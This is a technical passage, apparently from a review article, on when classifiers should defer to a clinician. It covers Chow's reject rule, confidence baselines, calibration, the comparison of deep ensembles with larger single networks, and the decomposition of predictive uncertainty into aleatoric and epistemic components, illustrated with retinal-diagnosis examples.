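$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the most probable class} & \text{if } \max_k p_k(x) \geq 1 - c \\ \text{refer to a person} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To prove the rule, we can minimize the expected loss on each case separately, because the choice made for one case doesn't affect the loss on any other. Answering "class $k$" is wrong with probability $1 - p_k(x)$, so that is its expected loss. The most probable class has the smallest expected loss, $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$. A referral has loss $c$. Answering is therefore at least as good as referring exactly when $1 - \max_k p_k(x) \leq c$, which rearranges to the rule.

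If a clinician's reading costs a fifth as much as a wrong diagnosis, $c$ is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same cost to explain why the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. Once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96.

Many clinics can't say how much worse an error is than a referral, but they do know how many cases their specialists can read. Chow considered this version too, and the solution has the same form. Suppose a clinic can refer 200 of 1,000 photographs and picks the 200 with the lowest top probabilities. Choosing a different 200 would mean keeping some of those photographs and referring an equal number whose top probabilities are at least as high, which can't lower the expected number of errors among the 800 it keeps. Franc, Prusa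 and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove the general result and add the case of a clinic that fixes a maximum error rate and wants to refer as few patients as possible. A threshold on the top probability solves all three problems, though cases exactly on the threshold sometimes need a random choice.

Ranking by the true top probability thus gives the lowest expected risk at every coverage, and so the lowest expected AURC. No other score computed from the same input can do better, including entropy, which can rank cases differently when there are more than two classes.

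The rule assumes equal costs, which is rarely true in medicine. In the general version, Franc and colleagues replace the chance of error with the expected cost of the best available answer:

$$r(x) = \min_{\hat y} \sum_{y} p_y(x)\, \ell(y, \hat y)$$

Here $\ell(y, \hat y)$ is the loss from answering $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 5 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For a photograph with a 0.1 probability of disease, "healthy" has an expected loss of 0.5 and "diseased" has one of 0.9, so the best answer has an expected loss of 0.5. For a photograph with a 0.9 probability of disease, the best answer has an expected loss of 0.1. Both photographs have a top probability of 0.9, but a clinician has much more reason to review the first. Unequal losses are therefore a reason to change how one combines the probabilities, but not a reason to train more networks.

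The assumption that the probabilities are correct matters more here. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), it is impossible in practice to know them exactly. Chow's proof shows what to do with correct probabilities, but experiments are needed to determine whether one network or an average of five comes closer to them.

### The baseline of 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the top probability of single classifiers on images, text and speech. Most of the text classifiers were very simple, and the one for film reviews was a linear model.

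| Task | Error rate | Mean top probability when wrong | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| News stories, 40 subjects | 7.6% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
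| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The digit network usually gave its right answers a higher probability than its wrong ones. Its wrong answers still had an average probability of 0.86, so the network looks untrustworthy if one takes its probabilities at face value.

A failure AUROC of 0.97 still leaves many needless referrals when mistakes are rare. The digit network made about 170 mistakes on 10,000 images. Hendrycks and Gimpel also computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged images that are real mistakes, averaged over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the mistakes. It was 48%, compared with 1.7% for flagging at random, so on average about half of the flagged images would have been classified correctly.

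They also tested the score on inputs from outside the training data. It separated photographs of the ten familiar classes from photographs of scenes 95% of the time. It did worst, at 61%, with a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and given words from weblogs. The tagger's average top probability on those words was 0.93. This test is harsh because it counts every weblog word as something to detect, even if the tagger labelled it correctly.

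The study showed that one network's top probability is informative, but not that it is the best score available. It didn't include an ensemble, and it found that adding a component that tries to reconstruct the input beat its own baseline on some tasks. Still, ten years later *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) calls the top probability the usual baseline, and the medical benchmark by Bernhardt and colleagues found no more elaborate score that beat it consistently.

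### Why overconfidence often doesn't matter

The obvious objection is that modern networks are overconfident, as Guo and colleagues found. Bernhardt and colleagues answer it with a simulation of two models that always predict the same class. They drew 10,000 cases, each with its own chance of a correct prediction, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model 1 reports that chance as its confidence. Model 2 squeezes it into the top tenth of the scale:

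$$\text{confidence}_2 = 0.9 + 0.1 \times \text{confidence}_1$$

Model 1 had an ECE of 0.02. Model 2's was 0.45, because its confidence averaged 0.95 but only half of its predictions were right. Both models still had a failure AUROC of 0.82, because model 2's formula keeps the cases in the same order as model 1's.

The answer fails once someone reads the threshold as a probability. A clinic might set a threshold of 0.9 to accept only predictions with at least a 90% chance of being right. With model 1, the clinic would keep the most confident tenth of cases, and about 95% of those predictions would be right. Model 2 gives every case a score of at least 0.9, so the clinic would refer nobody and be wrong half the time. Chow's cut-off of $1 - c$ fails in the same way, because it compares a probability with a cost. A clinic that picks its threshold from labelled cases avoids the problem, since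 a threshold of 0.99 on model 2 selects exactly the cases that 0.9 selects on model 1.

The other remedy is to recalibrate. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, divides every logit by one number $T$, chosen on labelled cases that the network didn't train on. Bernhardt and colleagues write that such rescaling has no effect on failure detection. With two classes this is exactly right, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number preserves their order. With three or more classes it isn't always true:

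| | Logits | Top probability, $T = 1$ | Top probability, $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 8, 7, 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Photograph B | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Suppose the leading class has one close rival in photograph A and two more distant rivals in photograph B. Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of distant rivals by a larger factor, relative to the leading class, than those of close ones. Photograph A can therefore have the lower top probability before scaling and B the lower one afterwards, so a clinic that can refer only one of them to a clinician would switch from A to B. This change could improve or worsen the ranking, so anyone who recalibrates a network with many classes should measure the failure AUROC again.

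The simulation also assumes that overconfidence doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, but real networks can make errors that do. Suppose a retinal network overestimates the probability of disease, so that a photograph with a true disease probability of 0.5 gets 0.8 and one with a true probability of 0.2 gets 0.5. The network is less confident about the second photograph, although the first is more uncertain. Leibig and colleagues suspected this sort of fault in their own network for mild retinopathy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and it proposes a separate threshold for each class. This would help the network in the example, which needs a stricter threshold for "diseased" than for "healthy". The repair is simple, but it requires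 enough labelled cases of each class to set the thresholds.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a language model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each word at its overall frequency. That model is perfectly calibrated, and so is a network that gives every patient a 10% chance of disease in a population where 10% have it. But the network's scores all tie, so its failure AUROC is 0.5.

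### One larger network against an ensemble

An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that this alone can lower its risk-coverage curve, even if its score is no better at separating errors from correct predictions. The ensemble's score could still be better than a well-ordered score from one network, but a fair comparison requires a single network that is as accurate as the ensemble.

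Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They trained five copies of each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and five copies of each of three designs on ImageNet. They also used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained. They tested the networks on the ordinary test photographs, newly collected photographs of the same classes, and photographs with artificial blur or fog.

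They first looked at what disagreement adds to an ensemble's uncertainty. Their main measure of uncertainty was the chance that two classes drawn at random from a distribution differ:

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

For an averaged distribution, this splits exactly into the variance among members, summed over the classes, and the members' mean uncertainty:

$$U(\bar p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{Var}_m\bigl(p_k^{(m)}\bigr) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)$$

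The three retinal networks give disease probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30. Their total uncertainty is 0.3942, of which 0.1876 comes from disagreement between the networks and 0.2066 from the individual networks' own uncertainty.

If disagreement carries information that a single network lacks, it should be higher for unfamiliar photographs even when the individual networks are no less certain about them. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles disagreed more on the shifted photographs overall. But among photographs with the same mean member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical for ordinary and shifted ones. The differences were a few percentage points, or not statistically significant, or both. Disagreement therefore rose along with the networks' own uncertainty, much of which a single network would have shown. A method can pass this test, as a Gaussian process, a statistical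 model with a good reputation for uncertainty estimates, did on a small artificial dataset.

The Brier score is the squared distance between a predicted distribution and the right answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Averaging improves on the members' mean Brier score by exactly the variance among them. For the retinal networks, the improvement is 0.1876 whether or not the patient has the disease. To find out what disagreement does measure, Abe and colleagues compared this gain, photograph by photograph, with the gain from replacing a small network with a larger one. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common 18-layer design, had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected photographs, and a wider single network had nearly the same scores. The two sets of gains correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs, about what one would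 expect from comparing two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

To control for accuracy across many models, they plotted each model's error on shifted photographs against its error on ordinary ones. Single networks and ensembles fell close to the same line, with fitted slopes and intercepts that differed by at most 1%. When they compared models that did equally well on ordinary photographs, they also saw no advantage for ensembles in average loss, Brier score or a measure of calibration error. Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and ensembles of mixed designs gave the same result. They concluded that, practical matters aside, they had found no reason to prefer a deep ensemble to a suitably chosen single network.

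### What it costs to find that network

Abe and colleagues claim that a single network can match an ensemble, but this is a different network from the ensemble's members, and someone has to find and train it. Their experiments confirm that one member does worse than the whole ensemble, so a hospital that already has a network would still gain by training four more copies.

They concede that finding a single network that matches an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and they describe ensembling as a reliable "black box" way to improve a network. Training one ImageNet network took them about 48 hours of computing time, so a five-member ensemble takes about 240 hours. A developer knows the ensemble's computing time in advance and can be fairly sure of some improvement, whereas looking for a matching single network may mean training several larger designs that fall short.

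The larger network may not take less compute to run than the ensemble, either. A later paper from the same circle of researchers describes the network that matched four copies of ResNet-18 as four times as wide. The number of weights in a typical layer is proportional to its inputs times its outputs, so quadrupling the width multiplies it by about 16, while using four copies multiplies it by 4. If that description is right, the network needed about four times as many weights as the ensemble to match its Brier score. However, Abe and colleagues cite other work in which a large network and an ensemble with similar numbers of weights perform about equally, so the comparison probably depends on the design.

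They measured accuracy, average loss, Brier score and calibration error. A clinic needs to know how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, which none of these metrics shows directly. Two models with the same Brier score can have different failure AUROCs. The correlation of 0.81 makes a large difference unlikely, but it's a correlation of gains in Brier score, and it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

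*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, ahead of approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It adds that their advantage narrows once each member is properly calibrated. A single network with temperature scaling may therefore provide some of the benefit credited to averaging.

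### Better members or more varied ones

If disagreement were the source of an ensemble's strength, making members disagree more should help. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on nearly 600 ensembles. An ensemble's loss equals its members' mean loss minus a term for diversity, which is zero when all members agree:

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{mean member loss} - \text{diversity}$$

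Training the members together with a reward for disagreeing helped ensembles of very small networks, as it had long helped ensembles of decision trees. It made ensembles of ResNet-18 and other large networks worse, while penalising disagreement often did no harm. The proposed explanation is that large networks are confident and right about most inputs, and the reward for disagreement damages those predictions most.

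They also assembled over 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing designs gave a slight gain over using copies of one design. Using stronger members gave a much bigger gain, even though stronger members disagreed less. For example, for a patient who has the disease, the three retinal networks have a mean loss of 0.440 and a diversity of 0.125, so the ensemble's loss is the difference, 0.315. Replacing the third network, which gave a probability of 0.30, with a better one that gives 0.95 lowers the diversity to 0.001, but it also lowers the mean loss to 0.056 and the ensemble's loss to 0.055.

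The result fits the view that disagreement among large networks is mostly a sign of remaining weakness. It doesn't show that one network is enough, since the recommendation is to build ensembles from stronger members. It also concerns loss, not how well disagreement flags errors. An ensemble whose members nearly always agree will make fewer mistakes, but the members may also agree on those that remain, and a referral rule based on disagreement would then catch few of them.

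### Support and dissent since 2024

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) derives the match between ensembles and larger models in a simple, solvable setting. Each model predicts a number, such as a house price, by computing $D$ fixed random functions of the input and combining them with trained weights. When $D$ exceeds the number of training examples, the model can fit all of them exactly. They prove that the average of infinitely many such models gives the same prediction, at every input, as one model with infinitely many random functions. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. When $D$ is smaller than the number of examples, the equivalence fails and averaging smooths out the members' errors, as in the classical account.

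In this setting, the variance among members is the expected squared difference between a finite model's prediction and the infinite model's. It therefore measures how much a bigger model would change the prediction, rather than how little data there is near the input.

The theorem is exact only when training puts no penalty on large weights, and approximate when the penalty is small. It covers models that predict numbers, so it doesn't directly apply to classifiers that average probabilities after a softmax. Neural networks trained on California house prices followed the same pattern less sharply. Cunningham and Pleiss also worked on both papers by Abe and colleagues, so this isn't an independent replication. In its review of earlier work, *One Model, Two Precisions* repeats the caution that a single larger network may offer the same benefits.

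Abe and colleagues also argued that nobody should treat ensemble members as true samples from a Bayesian posterior, because their disagreement doesn't rise on unfamiliar data as it should. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) disputes this, arguing that ensembles do perform exact Bayesian averaging if one learns the prior from the data. That may settle whether ensembles count as Bayesian, but it wouldn't by itself show that an ensemble flags more errors than an equally accurate single network.

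Ravanbakhsh and colleagues challenge this case more directly, with evidence from language models. They split a model's avoidable loss into a part that averaging several models removes and a part that remains because the models share it. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster. In one family of models trained on web text, the removable part falls in proportion to $N^{-0.162}$ and the shared part to $N^{-0.240}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters would cut the first by about 31% and the second by about 42%. Averaging therefore recovers a growing share of the avoidable loss, and at large sizes, several models can compete with one model with the same total number of parameters. If the trend holds for classifiers, the advice to train one bigger network would weaken as networks grow.

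They measured loss in predicting text, not the detection of wrong answers, and their analysis also partly supports the critics. Errors that all members share produce no disagreement, however many members the ensemble has, so every member can give the same wrong answer.

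## The case for measuring disagreement separately

Predictive entropy is high both when every network gives middling probabilities and when the networks are confident but contradict one another. Researchers who measure disagreement separately argue that these situations have different causes. The photograph may lack the information needed to classify it if every network gives middling probabilities, whereas if the networks contradict one another, the training data probably didn't establish how to classify such photographs, and more data of the right kind might fix that. Uncertainty from noise or ambiguity in the data is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge is called epistemic.

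A clinic that only needs to choose which cases to refer can ignore the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty if both lead to errors. The distinction matters more when the clinic decides what to do with a referred case, or when engineers decide which images to label next.

### Splitting predictive entropy

The entropy of the averaged distribution is never less than the members' mean entropy. To see what the gap measures, write it out:

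$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{(m)} \log p_k^{(m)}$$

In the first sum, replace the $\bar p_k$ in front of the logarithm with its definition, the mean of the members' probabilities. Both sums then run over the same members and classes, so they combine into one:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{(m)} \log \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\bigr)$$

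$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the classes really followed member $m$'s probabilities, it would be the extra average loss from predicting with $\bar p$ instead. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Predictive entropy therefore has two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{expected member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\bigr)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

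Suppose we pick a member at random, then draw a class from that member's probabilities. The second part is called the mutual information because it measures how much knowing the member would reduce our uncertainty about the class, on average. If all members give the same probabilities, it is zero.

The three networks that gave disease probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30 have divergences of 0.388, 0.129 and 0.577 bits from their average prediction. The mean divergence is 0.364 bits, equal to the gap calculated earlier, and the third network accounts for more than half of it.

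The identity is a standard result of information theory. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) traces its use in machine learning to Houlsby and colleagues, who proposed it in 2011 for choosing which examples to label, based on how much each new label would reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Depeweg and colleagues (2018) used the split to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. Their networks predicted numbers, according to *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021), but the idea carries over to classifiers. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes the split as standard for choosing examples to label, withholding predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

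### Two patients with the same average

Suppose three networks read photographs from two patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Disease probabilities from the three networks | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.50 |
| Averaged probability of disease | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predictive entropy, bits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected member entropy, bits | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Mutual information, bits | 0 | 0.48 |

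For patient B, the two confident networks each have an entropy of 0.286 bits and the third has 1 bit, so the mean is 0.524. The remaining 0.476 bits of predictive entropy come from disagreement. Predictive entropy and the top probability of the average are the same for both patients, so a clinic that uses either score would refer both patients or neither.

A clinician who saw the two parts might handle the patients differently. All three networks are uncertain about patient A's photograph, so the clinician might take a sharper one, use another kind of examination or look again in a few months. Patient B's photograph may be easy for a specialist to read, since two networks classified it confidently, though they had learned opposite rules for it. Engineers might check whether the training data lack photographs from that camera or patient group, and add this one to the training set with the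 specialist's grade.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, trained an ensemble on images from 501 whole-body scans of patients with melanoma, lymphoma or lung cancer and 513 scans of people without malignant lesions. For one scan with several tumours, both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were low for melanoma and high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest asking an expert to label more scans of those two cancers rather than spending time on more melanomas. The example is a single scan, and they didn't measure whether acting on the separate measures improved care.

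Zero disagreement also doesn't prove that the uncertainty comes from the photograph. Three networks trained on the same data can share the same gaps in what they learned, which would also produce a row like patient A's.

### Evidence that the split is useful

The strongest evidence comes from active learning, in which a system repeatedly picks unlabelled images, a person labels them, and engineers retrain the system on the enlarged set. Labelling hopelessly ambiguous images is largely wasted effort. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tested this with 1,000 clean handwritten digits mixed with 60,000 ambiguous ones. They started with 20 labelled digits and added the five highest-scoring ones each round until they had 300. An ensemble of three networks learned much better when it picked digits by mutual information than by predictive entropy, which is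 also high for ambiguous digits. With only clean digits, the gap was smaller, and the ensemble needed 155 labels to reach 90% accuracy with mutual information and 185 with predictive entropy.

Results for detecting unfamiliar inputs are mixed. Mukhoti and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Predictive entropy was higher for a random house number than for a random CIFAR-10 photograph 97.7% of the time, and mutual information was higher 97.2% of the time. On another set of everyday photographs, mutual information did slightly better than entropy, at 90.9% against 90.1%. It also did better with ImageNet networks on a deliberately difficult set, but it scored only 55% to 58%, and guessing would score 50%.

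They attribute this to the small number of ambiguous images in curated collections. When there is little noise, predictive entropy consists mostly of disagreement, so measuring disagreement separately adds little. It should help more with data like retinal photographs, which include many borderline cases. However, mutual information could work well for choosing which images to label and still rank wrong diagnoses poorly among such cases.

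Mukhoti and colleagues also prove a result that bears on using a single network. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose predictive entropies differ by at most $\epsilon$. Suppose the mutual information of $x_1$ is higher by more than $\delta$. Expected member entropy is what remains after subtracting mutual information from predictive entropy, so

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\bigl(p^{(m)}(x_1)\bigr) < \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\bigl(p^{(m)}(x_2)\bigr) - (\delta - \epsilon)$$

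Because a mean can't be lower unless at least one of its terms is, at least one member gives $x_1$ an entropy lower by more than $\delta - \epsilon$. When $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, that member is more confident about $x_1$, even though the ensemble disagrees more on it.

Patients A and B have equal predictive entropies, but patient B's mutual information is 0.476 bits higher. The first two networks give patient B opposite diagnoses, each with an entropy of only 0.286 bits, compared with 1 bit for patient A. A clinic that ran either network alone would therefore refer patient A but accept the network's diagnosis for patient B.

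The theorem guarantees only one such member, and the third network has the same entropy for both patients. The theorem also compares an ensemble with its own members, so it doesn't refute Abe and colleagues, who recommend a larger single network. It does show why an engineer can't assume that one member's entropy will preserve the ensemble's ranking.

### Objections to both components

Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra but dispute the names of the two terms. Their main counterexample is a model that has no information about the probability of disease and so gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 1. Its predictive entropy is 1 bit. The split attributes 0.72 bits of this to noise and only 0.28 to epistemic uncertainty, although one would expect almost all of it to be epistemic.

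Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a different belief, one that puts half its weight on a probability of exactly 0 and half on exactly 1. This belief reflects considerable knowledge, since it rules out every case in which the diagnosis is a matter of chance. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. An evenly spread belief scores lower because many of its hypotheses are close to the average and contribute little divergence.

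Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Sale and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, acknowledge that statisticians and decision theorists dispute the requirement that an even spread have the highest uncertainty. A clinic may also care more about conflict than ignorance, because conflict means that a different network would have given a different diagnosis.

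The objection to the noise term is harder to answer. Expected member entropy averages the members' estimates of the noise, and those estimates may be wrong. Patient B's estimated noise is 0.52 bits, most of it from the third network's probability of 0.5. If the photograph clearly shows disease and the third network never learned to recognize the sign, the true noise is zero. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. In the evenly spread case, the model's output implies only that the true noise is between 0 and 1 bit.

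To test how the two terms behave, researchers trained models on between 1% and 100% of the available images. True noise doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so the noise estimate should settle at a constant value, approaching it from below if the split is additive. In three of four cases, it started high and fell as the training set grew, so it must have included some uncertainty that more data removed.

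In another test, Wimmer and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits, in one version to 3 by 3 pixels. They expected the noise estimate to rise and mutual information to rise somewhat with it. With a deep ensemble, the noise estimate rose, but mutual information stayed low and nearly constant even as accuracy collapsed. With the Laplace approximation, which draws random variants of one trained network, mutual information rose at the lowest resolutions, while the noise estimate stayed small and even fell. They call the measures' behaviour inconsistent. A defender of the measures could reasonably disagree about the ensemble, since shrinking an image destroys information that no amount of training data could restore.

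### Why the two estimates rise together

If expected member entropy and mutual information measured separate things, some images should score high on one and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports the rank correlation between the two scores for twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A rank correlation of 1 means that both scores put the images in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. With correlations like these, the two scores would flag mostly the same photographs, so patients as different as A and B would be uncommon.

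Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet's training data, so networks should also have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing a related measure of disagreement with how much human annotators differed over each image, and got a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. However, the Mahalanobis score had the advantage of training on the same kind of image corruption that the test used, and it did not separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images.

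*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a theoretical reply to this benchmark. Where noise and difficulty occur together, valid estimates of the two must correlate strongly, so correlation alone doesn't show that the estimates have failed. A better test is whether each estimate responds only to its own source. Deep ensembles with the entropy split did best on that test, though no method passed completely. The reply makes a high correlation weaker evidence of failure, but it doesn't explain why the correlations are so far above the 0.45 that Mucsányi and colleagues attribute to the data.

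Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble can't produce every combination of mutual information and expected member entropy. If five networks are all completely certain about a two-class case, they can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so their mutual information must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Values in between are possible only if at least one network is less than completely certain, which raises expected member entropy.

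Suppose four networks give a disease probability of 0 and the fifth gives 0.01. Although only the fifth network has any doubt, most of the uncertainty counts as expected member entropy (0.016 bits) rather than disagreement, which is measured by mutual information (0.005 bits). With $N$ networks, this restriction can apply whenever expected member entropy is at most $1/N$ bits, or 0.2 bits for five networks. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary for two classes and support it with simulations for more than two.

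Large networks are very confident about most inputs, so many of their predictions fall in this restricted region. When Christensen and colleagues increased the size of the networks in an ensemble from 4 million to 41 million weights, the share of predictive entropy that came from disagreement fell to about 20%. Adding members to the ensemble raised that share. They also left three classes out of training and tested how well each measure detected images from those classes. Expected member entropy often did better than mutual information, the opposite of what the epistemic reading predicts. They don't claim that the arithmetic is the only cause, but the results mean that low mutual information from five large, confident networks is weak evidence that their prediction is reliable.

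Noise in the data can also make the epistemic estimate unreliable. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimates became little better than random when the data were substantially noisy. If that holds for medical images, the split would fail where it could be most useful.

### Other ways to measure the two components

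Mutual information depends on where the members' probabilities lie as well as on how far apart they are. Two networks that give 0.40 and 0.60 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two that give 0.79 and 0.99 have 0.09, although both pairs differ by 0.20. Wimmer and colleagues make the same point with probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, and report 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The second figure seems to be an error, because integrating the entropy over those ranges gives 0.039 and 0.043, which is still an increase but a smaller one than they report.

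Sale and colleagues remove this dependence by using variance. They treat each class as a yes-or-no question, split the variance of the answer into noise and disagreement, and add up each part over the classes. This gives the same split that Abe and colleagues used, where noise is the members' mean uncertainty and disagreement is the variance among members. Patient A has 0.50 of noise and no disagreement, and patient B has 0.23 of noise and 0.27 of disagreement. Because each class has its own pair of values before the final sum, a doctor who is worried about one cancer with an expensive treatment can look at the uncertainty for that cancer alone. One can split entropy class by class in the same way.

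*An Isotropic Approach* adopts the variance split and states that it avoids the faults found in mutual information, including that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. But Sale and colleagues prove that property only for the total. The disagreement term still lacks it because, with two classes, an even spread of beliefs from 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance, has a variance of 1/12 for each class, while equal weights on 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/4.

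The new measures also made little practical difference. When Sale and colleagues withheld the most uncertain CIFAR-10 predictions made by an ensemble of five networks, accuracy on the remaining predictions followed nearly the same curve whether they measured total uncertainty by variance or entropy. For detecting unfamiliar images, variance, class-by-class entropy and ordinary mutual information performed similarly on all four pairs of datasets they tried.

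Credal measures depart further from the original split. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that all count as plausible, with no weights to say which is more plausible than another. Shaker and Hüllermeier build one from an ensemble by letting each member's weight in the average rise or fall by up to a factor of two. They then take the lowest entropy in the set as the noise and the difference between the highest and lowest as the epistemic part:

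$$\text{noise} = \min_{q \in Q} H(q), \qquad \text{ignorance} = \max_{q \in Q} H(q) - \min_{q \in Q} H(q)$$

If patient B's three networks fit the training data equally well, each network's weight can range from 1/6 to 2/3, and the averaged probability of disease from 0.275 to 0.725. The noise is then 0.85 bits and the ignorance 0.15. If any one network may take all the weight, the probability can range from 0.05 to 0.95, so the noise falls to 0.29 bits and the ignorance rises to 0.71. The split between noise and ignorance depends heavily on how much reweighting the engineer allows, and Shaker and Hüllermeier used a default value for this limit without tuning it.

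Credal measures handle complete ignorance as Wimmer and colleagues wanted. If every probability from 0 to 1 is plausible, the noise is 0 and the ignorance is a full 1 bit. The generalized Hartley measure, an alternative measure of ignorance, also gives 1 bit, because with two classes it equals the width of the range of probabilities.

Shaker and Hüllermeier compared these measures on standard tabular datasets, using ensembles of ten decision trees and averaging over 100 runs. The credal and entropy versions of total uncertainty worked equally well for deciding which predictions to withhold. The Hartley measure seemed to do better than mutual information, and the lowest entropy better than expected member entropy. The difference between highest and lowest entropy did poorly. They tested small trees, not neural networks. A clinic that can refer cases by total uncertainty would have gained nothing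 by switching from the entropy version to the credal one.

Mukhoti and colleagues measure unfamiliarity without an ensemble. They train one network under a constraint that keeps different inputs apart in its internal features, then fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. An input counts as unfamiliar if its features lie far from all of these distributions. For the remaining inputs, the network's entropy measures ambiguity. This method matched or beat ensembles in several of their tests. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, however, it was the worst at recognising corrupted ImageNet photographs, scoring 0.675, where guessing would score 0.5.

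### Reducible by which data?

Better formulas for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty don't help if the two categories are unclear. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss. Most people would call the outcome random, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. The same uncertainty is therefore aleatoric in one model of the situation and epistemic in another. Similarly, the uncertainty from a blurred retinal photograph is aleatoric for a network that sees only that photograph, but epistemic for a clinic that can take another.

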